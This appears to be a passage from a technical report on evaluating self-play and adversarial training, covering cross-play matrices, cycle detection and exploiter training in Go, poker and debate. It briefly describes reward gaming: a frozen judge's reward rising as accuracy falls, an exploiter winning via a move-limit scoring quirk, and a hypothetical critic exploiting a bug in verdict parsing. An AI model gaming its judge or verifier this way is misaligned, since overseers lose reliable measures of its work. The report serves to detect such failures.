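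Scores also saturate. If a checkpoint already wins 99% of its games against a reference, gaining another 200 Elo points raises this to only 99.7%, too small a change to detect in 200 games. Adding stronger references as the checkpoint improves avoids this problem, but the curve can still flatten long before the agent is near equilibrium. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. The team then trained a second agent from scratch in the final version of the game, using about a fifth of the computing power, and it came to win over 98% of games against the first. The original run had levelled off by then, but its agent was not near equilibrium, because an agent at equilibrium in an evenly balanced game would not lose more than half its games to any opponent.

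References that resemble the training opponents are especially uninformative. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against its own past versions, so beating those versions in a test would be weak evidence of progress. *MARSHAL* (2025) trained language models on board and card games against fixed expert opponents and found that the models overfitted to them. If a developer adds a reference to training because the agent lost to it, that reference is no longer an independent test.

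Choosing checkpoints by their reference scores adds a further bias. If 50 equally strong checkpoints each play 200 games with a 50% chance of winning each game, the highest score among them will average about 58% by luck alone. Playing fresh games with the chosen checkpoint corrects for this luck, but not for any advantage the checkpoint gets by exploiting some peculiarity of the references.

A rising reward from a fixed judge can also be misleading. When Kenton and colleagues trained an answering model without a critic, the reward from the frozen judge kept rising while accuracy fell, so the checkpoint with the highest reward was not the most accurate one.

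*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that the agents that looked strongest were easy to beat. The researchers trained agents to play competitive Pokémon in four settings, with 1, 3, 10 or 30 possible teams. In the one-team setting, the agent with the highest Elo rating, 1768, lost 83 of 100 games to one rated 1717. The top-rated agent had also won games against a human who had qualified for the world championships. The researchers then trained a new opponent against the highest-rated agent from each setting. After three million training steps, each new opponent won nearly every game.

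Two programs can win about equally often against each other and still differ widely in how exploitable they are. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) describes a program that won 50.5% of its games against the champion of a card-game competition. Opponents trained to beat the champion won 90.1% of their games against it, while those trained to beat Rubin's program won 61.9%. The two tests used somewhat different search settings, but that is unlikely to explain a 28-point difference.

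### Poker programs that did worse than folding

No-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount they have, is too large for researchers to calculate exploitability exactly. Until 2016, they judged programs for this game mainly by tournaments. The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were close, with every match between them decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

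Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs with a method they call local best response. It plays real hands against a frozen program and can look up how that program would act with any cards. It works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the program might hold as equally likely, apart from pairs that include its own cards.
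2. Each time the program acts, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would act that way with those cards. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
3. On its own turn, it estimates the value of each possible bet, assuming that nobody will bet again afterwards, and picks the best.

Suppose the pot is 10 and the method can bet 10. The frozen program would fold 40% of the time, and the method would win 45% of the remaining hands. In those hands, the method gains 20 if it wins (the pot plus the program's matching 10) and loses 10 if it doesn't. The bet is therefore worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.1. If the method would win half of all hands without betting, not betting is worth 5, so it bets.

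Lisý and Bowling tested four poker programs against a crude strategy that looks only one move ahead. Two were Slumbot and Act1, which had come second and third in the 2016 competition, and the other two were older entries. The winner's developers could not take part in time. The strategy won about 4,020 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Slumbot, 3,302 against Act1, and even more against the older programs. A player who folds every hand loses only 750. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition.

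The tournament did not reveal these weaknesses because its leading programs had similar ones. All three solved a simplified version of poker that treated similar hands as identical, and Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to this simplification. None of them was designed to look for the resulting mistakes, so each was a poor test of the others.

Local best response can also fail to find a weakness. Against a program that distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes, the method lost 536 per hand when restricted to the same bet sizes. An exact best response with that restriction would have won 90. When the method could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403.

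### A Go program that lost to a poor player

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, cite an argument by Czarnecki and others that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, so cycles matter less among very strong players. If so, beating strong reference opponents would be good evidence that an agent is hard to beat. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

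An adversary network started with random weights and trained on games against KataGo, whose own weights were frozen. The adversary could query KataGo's network during training but could not see the weights. It first faced early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

In "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs", the first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. A new adversary, trained against the patched program, learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. Its training used about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program when KataGo examined 4,096 positions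 per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary was a weak Go player overall. KataGo beats top professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. In a conventional reference pool, the adversary would have looked like one of the weakest players, and a developer might well have dropped it as uninformative. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before its ring-shaped group was captured, so its evaluations did not reveal the weakness in time either.

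People had used KataGo as a training partner for years without reporting this weakness. Exploiting it did not require superhuman precision. One of the researchers learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

### Building a better pool

Opponents from independent training runs are an obvious addition, because they may play in ways the current agent has never faced. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* paired players from separate but identically configured runs of a simple laser-tag game. Their rewards were 34.2% lower on average than those of players who had trained together. There was no such loss in two other games, where the players did not need to coordinate, so the benefit of independent opponents depends on the game. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a test suite for groups of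 agents, tests agents alongside others they never met in training.

Independent runs with the same reward may still share blind spots, so it also helps to train some reference opponents with a different reward. Vinyals and colleagues held out a set of StarCraft agents trained to follow particular human strategies. Their main agents did better against this set as training went on, which is stronger evidence of progress than beating their own past versions. In debate, a developer could train some critics to attack only arithmetic and others to attack only unstated assumptions.

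The pool should also keep every strategy that has ever beaten the model, even if it does badly against other opponents. In the prover-verifier game, this means keeping every type of wrong solution that an earlier verifier accepted. A developer should look at the model's worst result against these references rather than the average, because one successful attack among fifty barely changes the average.

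Testing against a fixed pool of opponents takes little compute, because the developer only has to generate and score games, without training anything. The developer can therefore repeat the test throughout training and detect a collapse or a forgotten defence within hours. This makes the test useful even though it cannot show that a run has converged.

This test is limited because the reference opponents cannot adapt to the checkpoint. After KataGo's developers added positions from the ring attack to its training, the frozen adversary lost almost every game, so win rates against a reference pool would have made the weakness look repaired. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated program, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games.

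## Cross-play matrices between checkpoints

A cross-play matrix uses checkpoints from the training run itself as opponents, so it isn't limited to the reference opponents a developer thought to freeze. The developer saves checkpoints throughout the run, plays each one against all the others, and records the results in a table where entry Wᵢⱼ is checkpoint i's win rate against checkpoint j. Because the table compares early, middle and late checkpoints directly, it can reveal that a model has returned to strategies it had abandoned.

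### Building the matrix

1. **Choose the checkpoints.** Twenty, saved at equal intervals, make a readable table.
2. **Play every pair in both roles.** If one model writes both answers and critiques, checkpoint 7 answers while checkpoint 12 criticizes, and then they swap on the same questions. Without the swap, an advantage of the answering role would look like an advantage of one checkpoint.
3. **Fill in the win rates**, counting a draw as half a win. Since Wⱼᵢ = 1 − Wᵢⱼ, each pair has to play only once. The diagonal, where a checkpoint meets itself, must come out at 50%, so a few diagonal matches are a cheap test of the scoring code.
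4. **Attach errors.** The standard error of a win rate over N games is at most 0.5/√N. Telling 52% from 50% at two standard errors requires 0.02 = 2 × 0.5/√N, or 2,500 games. Telling 60% from 50% takes only 100.

Twenty checkpoints make 190 pairs, so playing 2,500 games per pair takes 475,000 games, which is a lot of compute when every game is a debate between language models. The error formula also assumes that games are independent. If the developer has only 250 questions and runs ten debates on each, debates on the same question will tend to end the same way, and the real error will be larger than the formula suggests. Even with independent games, about 9 of the 190 entries would be more than two standard errors from 50% if all the checkpoints were equally strong.

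### What the patterns look like

If the rows and columns both run from the oldest checkpoint to the newest, the entries below the diagonal show newer checkpoints playing against older ones.

| Run | Entries below the diagonal |
|---|---|
| Steady progress | Above 50% everywhere, and higher further from the diagonal |
| Cycling | Stripes parallel to the diagonal, alternately above and below 50% |
| Forgetting | Above 50% near the diagonal, with a patch below 50% where late checkpoints meet certain early ones |
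| Plateau | Close to 50% throughout the block of late checkpoints |

The stripes also give the length of the cycle. If a run returns to the same strategy every ten checkpoints, each checkpoint beats those one to four back, is even with the one five back and loses to those six to nine back.

A plateau is harder to interpret because converged, stalled and drifting runs can all produce a block of 50s. Comparing whole rows helps detect drift, since checkpoints that play the same way get the same results against every opponent in the table. If two checkpoints draw with each other but have different rows, that suggests drift. But the block can't distinguish a converged run from a stalled one, such as two rock-paper-scissors players that always play rock.

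### Four checkpoints that go nowhere

Suppose a run saves four checkpoints. Each one beats the previous checkpoint in 60% of games and the one two checkpoints earlier in 55%, but checkpoint 4 wins only 35% of games against checkpoint 1.

| Win rate of | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 | Average against the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 50% | 40% | 45% | 65% | 50.0% |
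| Checkpoint 2 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 45% | 48.3% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 55% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 51.7% |
| Checkpoint 4 | 35% | 55% | 60% | 50% | 50.0% |

The average scores hardly change between checkpoints, and the newest checkpoint does no better overall than the oldest. A developer who compared each checkpoint only with its predecessor would still see three steps of progress. An Elo curve based on those three matches would rise 211 points and predict that checkpoint 4 beats checkpoint 1 in 77% of games.

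The four checkpoints in the example form four groups of three, two of which are cycles. Checkpoint 4 beats 2, which beats 1, which beats 4. Checkpoint 4 also beats 3, which beats 1, which beats 4. For larger tables, *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives a quick way to count three-way cycles. The method puts a 1 wherever the row player beats the column player and a 0 elsewhere, then cubes this matrix. Each diagonal entry of the result is the number of three-way cycles through that checkpoint, because it counts the ways to leave the checkpoint and return in exactly three steps. Here the entries are 2, 1, 1 and 2. They add up to 6, and each cycle is counted three times, so there are two cycles.

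The same trick fails for longer cycles, because it would also count routes that visit a checkpoint twice. This matters less if no pair is exactly even, because any longer cycle then includes three checkpoints that form a cycle themselves. In a cycle of four or more, the match between one member and the member two places along closes a shorter cycle whichever of them wins, and repeating the step eventually leaves a cycle of three.

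Random error creates cycles too. Three matches can end in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so if every result were a coin toss, a quarter of all groups of three would be cycles. A converged run with twenty checkpoints has 1,140 such groups and would show about 285 false cycles. It is therefore safer to count only cycles in which all three results clearly differ from 50%. Neither cycle in the example passes this test with 100 games per pair, because each depends on a 55% result, which would take 400 games to confirm.

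### Separating a ranking from a cycle

Counting treats a 51% win rate the same as a 99% win rate. Another method uses the size of each result to split the matrix into a part that a ranking can explain and a part that it cannot. "Re-evaluating Evaluation" (Balduzzi et al., 2018) gives the formulas.

Subtract 50% from every entry to get a new table A. This table is skew-symmetric, meaning that the entry for i against j is minus the entry for j against i. Give each checkpoint a rating rᵢ equal to the average of its row, including the zero on the diagonal. The ranking part of the result between i and j is rᵢ − rⱼ, and the cyclic part is whatever remains:

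Aᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + Cᵢⱼ

In the example, the four ratings are 0, −1.25, +1.25 and 0 percentage points.

| Match | Result minus 50 | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | +10 | −1.25 | +11.25 |
| 3 against 2 | +10 | +2.5 | +7.5 |
| 4 against 3 | +10 | −1.25 | +11.25 |
| 3 against 1 | +5 | +1.25 | +3.75 |
| 4 against 2 | +5 | +1.25 | +3.75 |
| 4 against 1 | −15 | 0 | −15 |

Each checkpoint's entries in the cyclic part add up to zero, so its total gains against some opponents equal its total losses against others. The ranking and cyclic parts are also orthogonal, so their sums of squared entries add up to that of the full results matrix. The ranking part accounts for 2% of that total and the cyclic part for 98%.

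Such a percentage means little without an estimate of the noise. A ranking of n checkpoints has n − 1 free numbers, while the cyclic part, as Hamilton and colleagues note, has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. For 100 checkpoints, that is 99 against 4,851. Random error spreads evenly over all of them, so about 98% of it ends up in the cyclic part, and a converged run whose matrix held only noise would look almost purely cyclic. The sum of squares of the cyclic part should therefore be compared with what noise alone would produce, about (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 × 0.25/N for N games per pair. In the example, the sum is 0.056. Noise would contribute about 0.025 of that with 30 games per pair, but only about 0.002 with 400.

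When results are lopsided, subtracting ratings based on raw win rates can give impossible predictions. If A beats B in 90% of games and B beats C in 90%, it would predict that A beats C in 130%. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore apply the split to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, which makes the ranking part match the Elo formula. Log-odds become infinite when one side wins every game, so very one-sided matches need some correction first.

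The cyclic part can be large even when there is no cycle. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives an example with four players, each of whom beats everyone ranked below them. In win rates, player 2 beats players 3 and 4 in 53% of games but loses 94% of games to player 1. The heavy losses to player 1 pull player 2's average below player 3's, so Elo and the ranking part both put player 3 above player 2, although player 2 wins most of their games. A three-way cycle always produces a cyclic part, but a cyclic part may only mean that the margins of victory don't fit a single scale, so it is best to count the cycles as well as compute the split.

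### The disc game

In their 2019 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues describe a game that is nothing but a cycle. Each player is a point in a disc, and a player at (v₁, v₂) scores

v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

against a player at (w₁, w₂). This equals the product of the two points' distances from the centre, times the sine of the angle between them. Each point therefore beats everything in the half of the disc on one side of it and loses to everything in the other half. Three points spaced evenly around a circle play rock-paper-scissors, and the nearer they are to the centre, the closer their matches become.

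The disc game is the xy game from the start of this report, played twice with the roles swapped. A player uses v₁ when it wants xy to be high and v₂ when it wants xy to be low, so its total payoff over the two games is the formula above. The centre of the disc is the equilibrium. If the disc has radius 1, a point's exploitability is its distance from the centre, because the best reply is on the rim a quarter-turn away and wins by that distance.

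As in the xy game, a player that trains against a copy of itself by small gradient steps circles the centre and drifts outward. Until the player reaches the rim, each new checkpoint beats the previous one but is easier to exploit. The cross-play matrix of this run would have clean diagonal stripes.

Every skew-symmetric matrix is a sum of disc games, so disc games can also be used to plot real matrices. The standard Schur decomposition finds the disc game that accounts for the largest share of the results and gives each checkpoint a position in it. When Balduzzi and colleagues plotted populations of 40 players this way, a transitive game formed a line and a cyclic one formed a near-circle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) recommends applying the decomposition directly to the log-odds, without first subtracting an Elo-style ranking, because that ranking may be misleading.

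### Solving the matrix as a game

The cross-play matrix is the payoff table of a small zero-sum game in which two players each pick a saved checkpoint and the checkpoints then play each other. A computer can find the game's equilibrium quickly. The equilibrium assigns each checkpoint a probability, and a player who draws checkpoints with these probabilities at least breaks even on average against every checkpoint in the table.

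In a run with steady progress, the newest checkpoint gets all the probability. In the four-checkpoint example, checkpoint 3 gets one half, checkpoint 1 gets one third, checkpoint 4 gets one sixth and checkpoint 2 gets none. This mixture scores 50% against checkpoints 1, 3 and 4 and 52.5% against checkpoint 2. No single checkpoint scores more than 40% against its worst opponent among the four. A developer who kept only the newest checkpoint would have the one with the lowest worst-case score, 35%.

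The equilibrium doesn't change if the table contains many copies of one strategy, which is useful because checkpoints saved late in training are often near-copies. An average or an Elo rating rises when someone adds copies of an opponent that a player beats, which is partly why Balduzzi and colleagues proposed this way of evaluating players in 2018. There can be several equilibria, so they choose the one that spreads the probability most evenly.

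### When the two players have different roles

In some games, two models in the same role cannot play each other, as with two debate critics or two verifiers. If separate models fill the two roles, the matrix has checkpoints of one role in the rows and checkpoints of the other in the columns. It need not be square, and its diagonal, which pairs models from the same point in training, is the training curve.

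A cross-play matrix can have sneaky provers as rows and verifiers as columns, both ordered from oldest to newest, with each entry giving the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. If the acceptance rate rises down a column, newer provers are finding better attacks on that column's verifier. If it falls from left to right along a row, newer verifiers are learning to reject that row's solutions. Both can happen while the diagonal stays at 10%. If the rate rises again towards the right end of a row, the newer verifiers have lost a defence. This matrix takes fairly little compute because each prover writes its solutions once and every verifier scores the same texts.

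When the two players have different roles, the shortest possible cycle between their checkpoints has four steps. Here is one for an early and a late checkpoint of each debater.

| Answerer's win rate | Early critic | Late critic |
|---|---|---|
| Early answerer | 70% | 50% |
| Late answerer | 55% | 65% |

Training starts with the early checkpoints of both models, and the answerer wins 70%. The critic improves and cuts this to 50%, then the answerer adapts and gets back to 65%. The critic would now do better by reverting to its early checkpoint, which holds the late answerer to 55%. The answerer would then do better by reverting to its own early checkpoint, which wins 70% against the early critic.

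The split from the previous pages also works here. Balduzzi and colleagues subtract the overall average, a skill score for each row and a difficulty score for each column. Both answerers average 60%, so neither is better overall. They average 5 points more against the early critic than against the late one. That difference accounts for 10% of the squared variation around the overall average, and the other 90% depends on which answerer meets which critic.

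A developer can look for such loops in a large table by sampling. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, repeatedly draw two random policies for each role and examine the resulting two-by-two table. The share of these tables that contain a loop shows how cyclic the game is around those policies. As with three-way cycles, noise produces some of the loops. A loop occurs whenever the two highest entries lie on the same diagonal, which happens a third of the time when all four entries are random.

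### What matrices have shown in practice

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) built matrices for several self-play training methods in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*. Their game was ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors between players who remember the last three rounds. For each method, they saved 100 checkpoints over 12,800 training games and played 30 games for every matrix entry. One matrix therefore took at least 148,500 games (30 for each of the 4,950 pairs of checkpoints), more than eleven times as many as the training it measured.

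The choice of training opponents had a clear effect on the matrices:

- When the model played only its current self, each checkpoint beat the ones just before it, and almost all of them alternated between winning and losing against the rest of the run.
- When it played opponents drawn from its entire history, most checkpoints beat most earlier ones, which is close to the ideal pattern.
- When it played opponents from only the later half of its history, it beat those but lost to the checkpoints that had just dropped out of the pool.
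- The fourth method, policy-space response oracles, repeatedly solves the matrix of past policies as a game and trains a new policy against the resulting mixture. It made progress, but from about the 37th checkpoint on, the policies lost to checkpoints 20 to 26, and increasingly so.

With 30 games per entry, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a single entry is weak evidence. The patterns are more reliable because they span hundreds of entries. Each matrix comes from one training run, though Hernandez and colleagues say the runs were typical.

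They also solved each matrix as a game, and the solutions were unstable. The 92nd checkpoint of the fourth method had the largest probability, about 3%, when the matrix ended at that checkpoint, but only about 1% once they added the last eight checkpoints. A checkpoint's probability in the solution is therefore a poor basis for choosing which checkpoint to keep.

Hernandez and colleagues also put the checkpoints of one method in the rows and those of another in the columns, then solved the resulting matrix to see which population was better as a whole. The population from plain self-play, whose own matrix showed cycling, did as well as or better than the one trained on its entire history, so a tidy matrix can be misleading. They suggest that plain self-play quickly visits rock, paper and scissors, and that a mixture of those three can imitate almost any strategy in the game. A cycling run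 can thus contain a good mixture even though none of its checkpoints is good.

### Where cycles concentrate

Czarnecki and colleagues studied which games have cycles and at what level of skill. For each of several board games, such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards, they assembled about 1,000 programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. They played the programs against each other and solved the resulting matrix. The programs with positive probability in the solution formed the top cluster. They then removed these programs, solved the matrix for the rest, and repeated this until none remained. A large cluster means many programs of similar strength beat one another in loops.

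The clusters were small among the strongest and weakest programs and largest in between. Plotted with strength on the vertical axis, the games look like spinning tops. Cycles should then be most common in the middle of training and rarer near the end. Among the 888 agents that DeepMind trained for StarCraft II, Marris and colleagues found cycles more often around policies from the middle of training than around early or late ones. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that this evidence is biased because DeepMind trained later agents specifically to beat earlier ones, which makes the early agents lose to nearly every other agent whatever the game is like.

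In some games, such as Colonel Blotto, the clusters keep growing with strength. Each Blotto player secretly divides a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, and stronger players have to randomize over more and more plans. In the disc game, training against a larger set of opponents never stopped the cycling, whereas in most of the board games it did once the set was large enough. We don't know whether debate resembles Connect Four or Blotto in this respect, and the answer affects how much a developer should worry about cycles between two very strong debaters.

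Even for Go, the narrow top describes only the sampled programs, which came from ordinary tree search. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that full-sized Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Each player in their construction uses its early stones to encode an identity number, reads the opponent's number, and then wins or resigns according to a fixed list. Nobody would play like this, but it shows that the rules of a game put almost no limit on cycles. The weak Go adversary that beat KataGo is a less artificial exception, since it completed a cycle that includes a superhuman player.

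### Programs that a language model wrote

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in Core War, a programming game in which two or more small programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash each other. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and revises the programs, and a search procedure keeps the best ones. Each round produces a champion that has to beat the champions of the previous K rounds. The players are the programs, and the language model's weights never change.

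Kumar and colleagues counted every set of three champions in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Increasing the history length K from 1 to 10 cut the total number of these cycles, across all runs from 96 starting points, by 77%. A longer history also suppressed cycling in the rock-paper-scissors matrices of Hernandez and colleagues. The cycle count does not measure how decisive the wins within each cycle were.

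The runs with K = 1 had many cycles but still improved. Kumar and colleagues tested the champions on 317 human-written programs, and the share that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds at every history length. So cycles in a matrix don't show that a run has stopped improving, and a developer needs outside opponents to check whether it has. The champions' results against these programs also changed less from round to round. Part of this slowdown comes from the growing pool, because each new champion is a smaller fraction of it. The fitted trend implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

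### Older plots from simulated evolution

Researchers who simulate evolution had the same problem in the 1990s, when they evolved two populations against each other, such as pursuers and evaders. A population's success rate against its current rivals did not show whether either side was improving. In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed plotting "current individual versus ancestral opponent", or CIAO. They tested the best individual of every generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations and drew each result as one pixel. The plot is half of a cross-play matrix, and Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano later filled in the other half by playing the champions of all generations against each other.

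Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish three kinds of progress in competitive evolution. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress means doing better against earlier ones as well, and global progress means doing better against opponents the population has never met. They report that the most common outcome is a limit cycle, in which populations repeatedly abandon and rediscover similar strategies. A cross-play matrix separates local from historical progress, but it cannot establish global progress.

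### What a matrix misses

Checkpoint spacing limits which cycles are visible. With a step size of 0.1, the xy game completes a lap every 63 steps. A developer who saves a checkpoint every 63 steps always catches the players in the same part of the lap, so the matrix looks like a plateau even though the run is cycling. Saving every 60 steps is more misleading, because each checkpoint then seems to lose narrowly to the one before, and the matrix shows a slow cycle of 21 checkpoints in the wrong direction. Getting the direction right takes more than two checkpoints per lap, and seeing the stripes clearly takes several more.

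Nobody knows in advance how long a cycle will be, so it makes sense to save a few bursts of closely spaced checkpoints along with the regular ones. If two checkpoints ten steps apart differ more in their results than two a thousand steps apart, the regular spacing is too wide.

Detecting slow cycles requires comparing checkpoints that are far apart in training. To save games, a developer might play each checkpoint only against its last few predecessors, which fills in a band along the diagonal. In the four-checkpoint example, a band that reaches back two checkpoints contains five results, all above 50%, and looks like steady progress. The only evidence of a cycle is the result between the newest checkpoint and the oldest, which the band leaves out. If money is short, it is better to play all pairs of a few checkpoints than only neighbouring pairs of many. Kenton and colleagues drew a heatmap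 of early against late checkpoints for their debate run. No matrix can reveal a cycle that takes longer than the training run.

A cross-play matrix omits strategies that training never visited. Including checkpoints from independent runs adds some of these, but runs with the same rewards may miss the same strategies. KataGo's checkpoints could have played each other for years without revealing the ring attack, because training had not led any of them to use it.

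## Estimating exploitability by training an opponent against a frozen policy

Reference opponents and old checkpoints can use only the strategies they already have. A developer can test whether another strategy would beat a policy by training a new opponent, called an exploiter, against it. The adversary that beat KataGo was an exploiter.

### The procedure

1. **Freeze the policy.** This means fixing its weights and everything else that affects its play, such as how randomly it chooses and how far it searches ahead.
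2. **Put a new learner in the other seat.** To test a debater that answers questions, the learner is a critic. To test a verifier, it is a prover.
3. **Train the learner only to beat the frozen policy.**
4. **Switch off learning and play fresh games.** The learner's average payoff in these games gives the estimate.

Because the opponent no longer changes, the players can't circle each other, and a rising score means that the learner is getting better.

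The opponent must be evaluated on new games because its training scores include the effects of its random exploration. If a developer selects the checkpoint with the highest training score, that score is also partly due to luck.

### Why the result is a lower bound

Let x be the frozen policy and z the exploiter. Exploitability takes the maximum over every possible opponent y′, and z is one of them, so

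f(x, z) ≤ max f(x, y′)

f(x, z) − v ≤ max f(x, y′) − v = exploitability of x.

Sampling error weakens the bound slightly. If an exploiter wins 70% of 1,000 games in a symmetric game, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so a cautious developer would claim an exploitability of at least 0.17 instead of 0.2.

The value v is unknown for debate, but one exploiter can still show that an answerer and critic have not converged. Suppose the current critic averages 0.25 against the frozen answerer and a new critic averages 0.35. The critic's side could gain at least 0.10 by switching, so the pair is not at an equilibrium.

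A failed exploiter is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The frozen policy may be hard to beat, or the learner may have trained too briefly, started from a poor initialization or got stuck.

The proof also assumes that the exploiter plays the real game. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained an exploiter that learned to drag games out to a 900-move limit, where the software scored the unfinished board. They worried that it could win this way from positions it would lose if play continued. Counting such games as losses cut the share of games that reached the limit from 59% to 22%, and a harsher penalty eliminated them. In debate, a critic might exploit a bug in the code that reads the judge's verdict, and we would then learn nothing about the answerer from the critic's score.

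### How close the bound comes to the exact value

Timbers and colleagues built an exploiter that combines a neural network with search, as AlphaZero does for chess and Go. In games with hidden information, the exploiter works out how likely each hidden situation is from the frozen policy's moves so far. It samples one situation and simulates the rest of the game, using the frozen policy for the opponent's moves.

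The new exploiter was first tested in cases where the exact value could be computed. Against a player that moves at random, it found 95% to 99% of that value in eight small games and 90% in limit Texas hold'em, where local best response, the poker method that looks only one move ahead, found 65%. Against a hold'em player that always raises, the new exploiter found 89%.

A player that moves at random or always raises is easy to exploit because it ignores the state of the game. Timbers and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested their method against rough approximations of equilibrium policies in small games. Even so, an exploiter that finds 90% of a crude weakness may find a much smaller share of a subtle one.

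They then used the exploiter against strong agents, including several of the AlphaZero type, and report that it could exploit them. They had no exact values to compare with here, but they did not need any, because a successful exploiter proves a weakness even if it is imperfect. The tests in small games matter more when the exploiter fails to find a weakness.

### Liar's Poker: a score that falls during training

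A developer can check whether a policy is getting harder to beat by training a new exploiter against each of several checkpoints. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues did this in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) for Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker. Each player holds hidden digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. The final bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is right and pays each opponent one unit if it is wrong.

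In the three-player version, Dewey and colleagues trained a separate exploiter for each seat, for a million steps, against two frozen copies of Solly. Against a Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, the exploiters earned about 1.0 per round, where 2 would mean winning every round with a successful bid. Against later checkpoints, they earned about 0.25.

The game is zero-sum, so three copies of Solly average zero across the seats. A gain of 0.25 therefore shows that even the later checkpoints were not at an equilibrium.

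The fall from 1.0 to 0.25 suggests progress but doesn't prove it, because both figures are lower bounds, as Dewey and colleagues note. Solly's true exploitability could have fallen less, or not at all, if its remaining weaknesses had become harder for this kind of exploiter to find. Dewey and colleagues also tried a network with hidden layers four times as large, which did no better, so network size was probably not the limit. A different learning method might still have found more.

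The exploiter was also more informative than a match against experts. In the two-player version, Solly lost an average of 12 units per 100 hands to the exploiter over 1,000 hands (standard error 3). Against elite human players, it lost 4 units over 100 hands (standard error 10), a result too uncertain to tell whether it was better or worse than them.

### Street Fighter: every trained policy loses

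In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared five training methods on the video game *Street Fighter II*. Two were forms of independent learning, in which each player trains only against the other's current version. The other three used a population of opponents. Fictitious self-play picks past opponents with equal probability, policy-space response oracles picks them with probabilities found by solving the matrix game between past policies, and league training, the method from the StarCraft project, trains some agents specifically to beat the main ones.

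For each method, they froze the model with the highest Elo rating on each side of the screen and trained an exploiter against it with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They call the exploiter's win rate "exploitability", so 50% is break-even.

| Training method | Best Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
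| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent learning, one side slower | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |

None of these policies was near an equilibrium, and their Elo ratings were a poor guide to how they fared against an exploiter. The left-hand league agent was rated 600 points above the independent learner, which predicts it would win 97% of their games, yet exploiters beat the two about equally often. Human players could also beat the models fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as blocking and landing well-timed low kicks.

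The experiment tested single checkpoints, although two of the population methods are designed to produce mixtures of policies. A mixture might have been harder to exploit, but developers usually deploy a single checkpoint, so testing one is more relevant to practice.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair in Go

If training an exploiter reveals a weakness, the obvious response is to train the policy against that exploiter and then repeat the test. Tseng and colleagues did this for nine rounds. They began with a 2022 KataGo network and the ring-attack adversary that had beaten it. Each round had two steps:

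1. They froze the latest attacker and trained the defender further. The defender played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate levelled off.
2. They froze the defender and trained the attacker further, until it won most of its games at a chosen level of search or used up its budget.

The defence repaired a known weakness in 282 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor). The attack that found the next weakness took 5,114, about 18 times as many.

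By the usual measures, the defenders made steady progress. Each quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained on when examining 256 positions per move, and typically beat all the earlier attackers too when examining at least 16. Cross-play between defenders and attackers showed no sign of forgetting, probably because the defender's training data still included games from every earlier round.

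Tseng and colleagues then tested the ninth defender against three attackers that were not used to train it. One was the attacker from the ninth round. The other two started from checkpoints of the original ring-attack run and never trained against the first eight defenders.

| Attacker | Training compute, relative to the defender's | Defender's positions per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
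| Ninth-round attacker | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Ninth-round attacker | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| New attacker from an early checkpoint | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| New attacker from an early checkpoint | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
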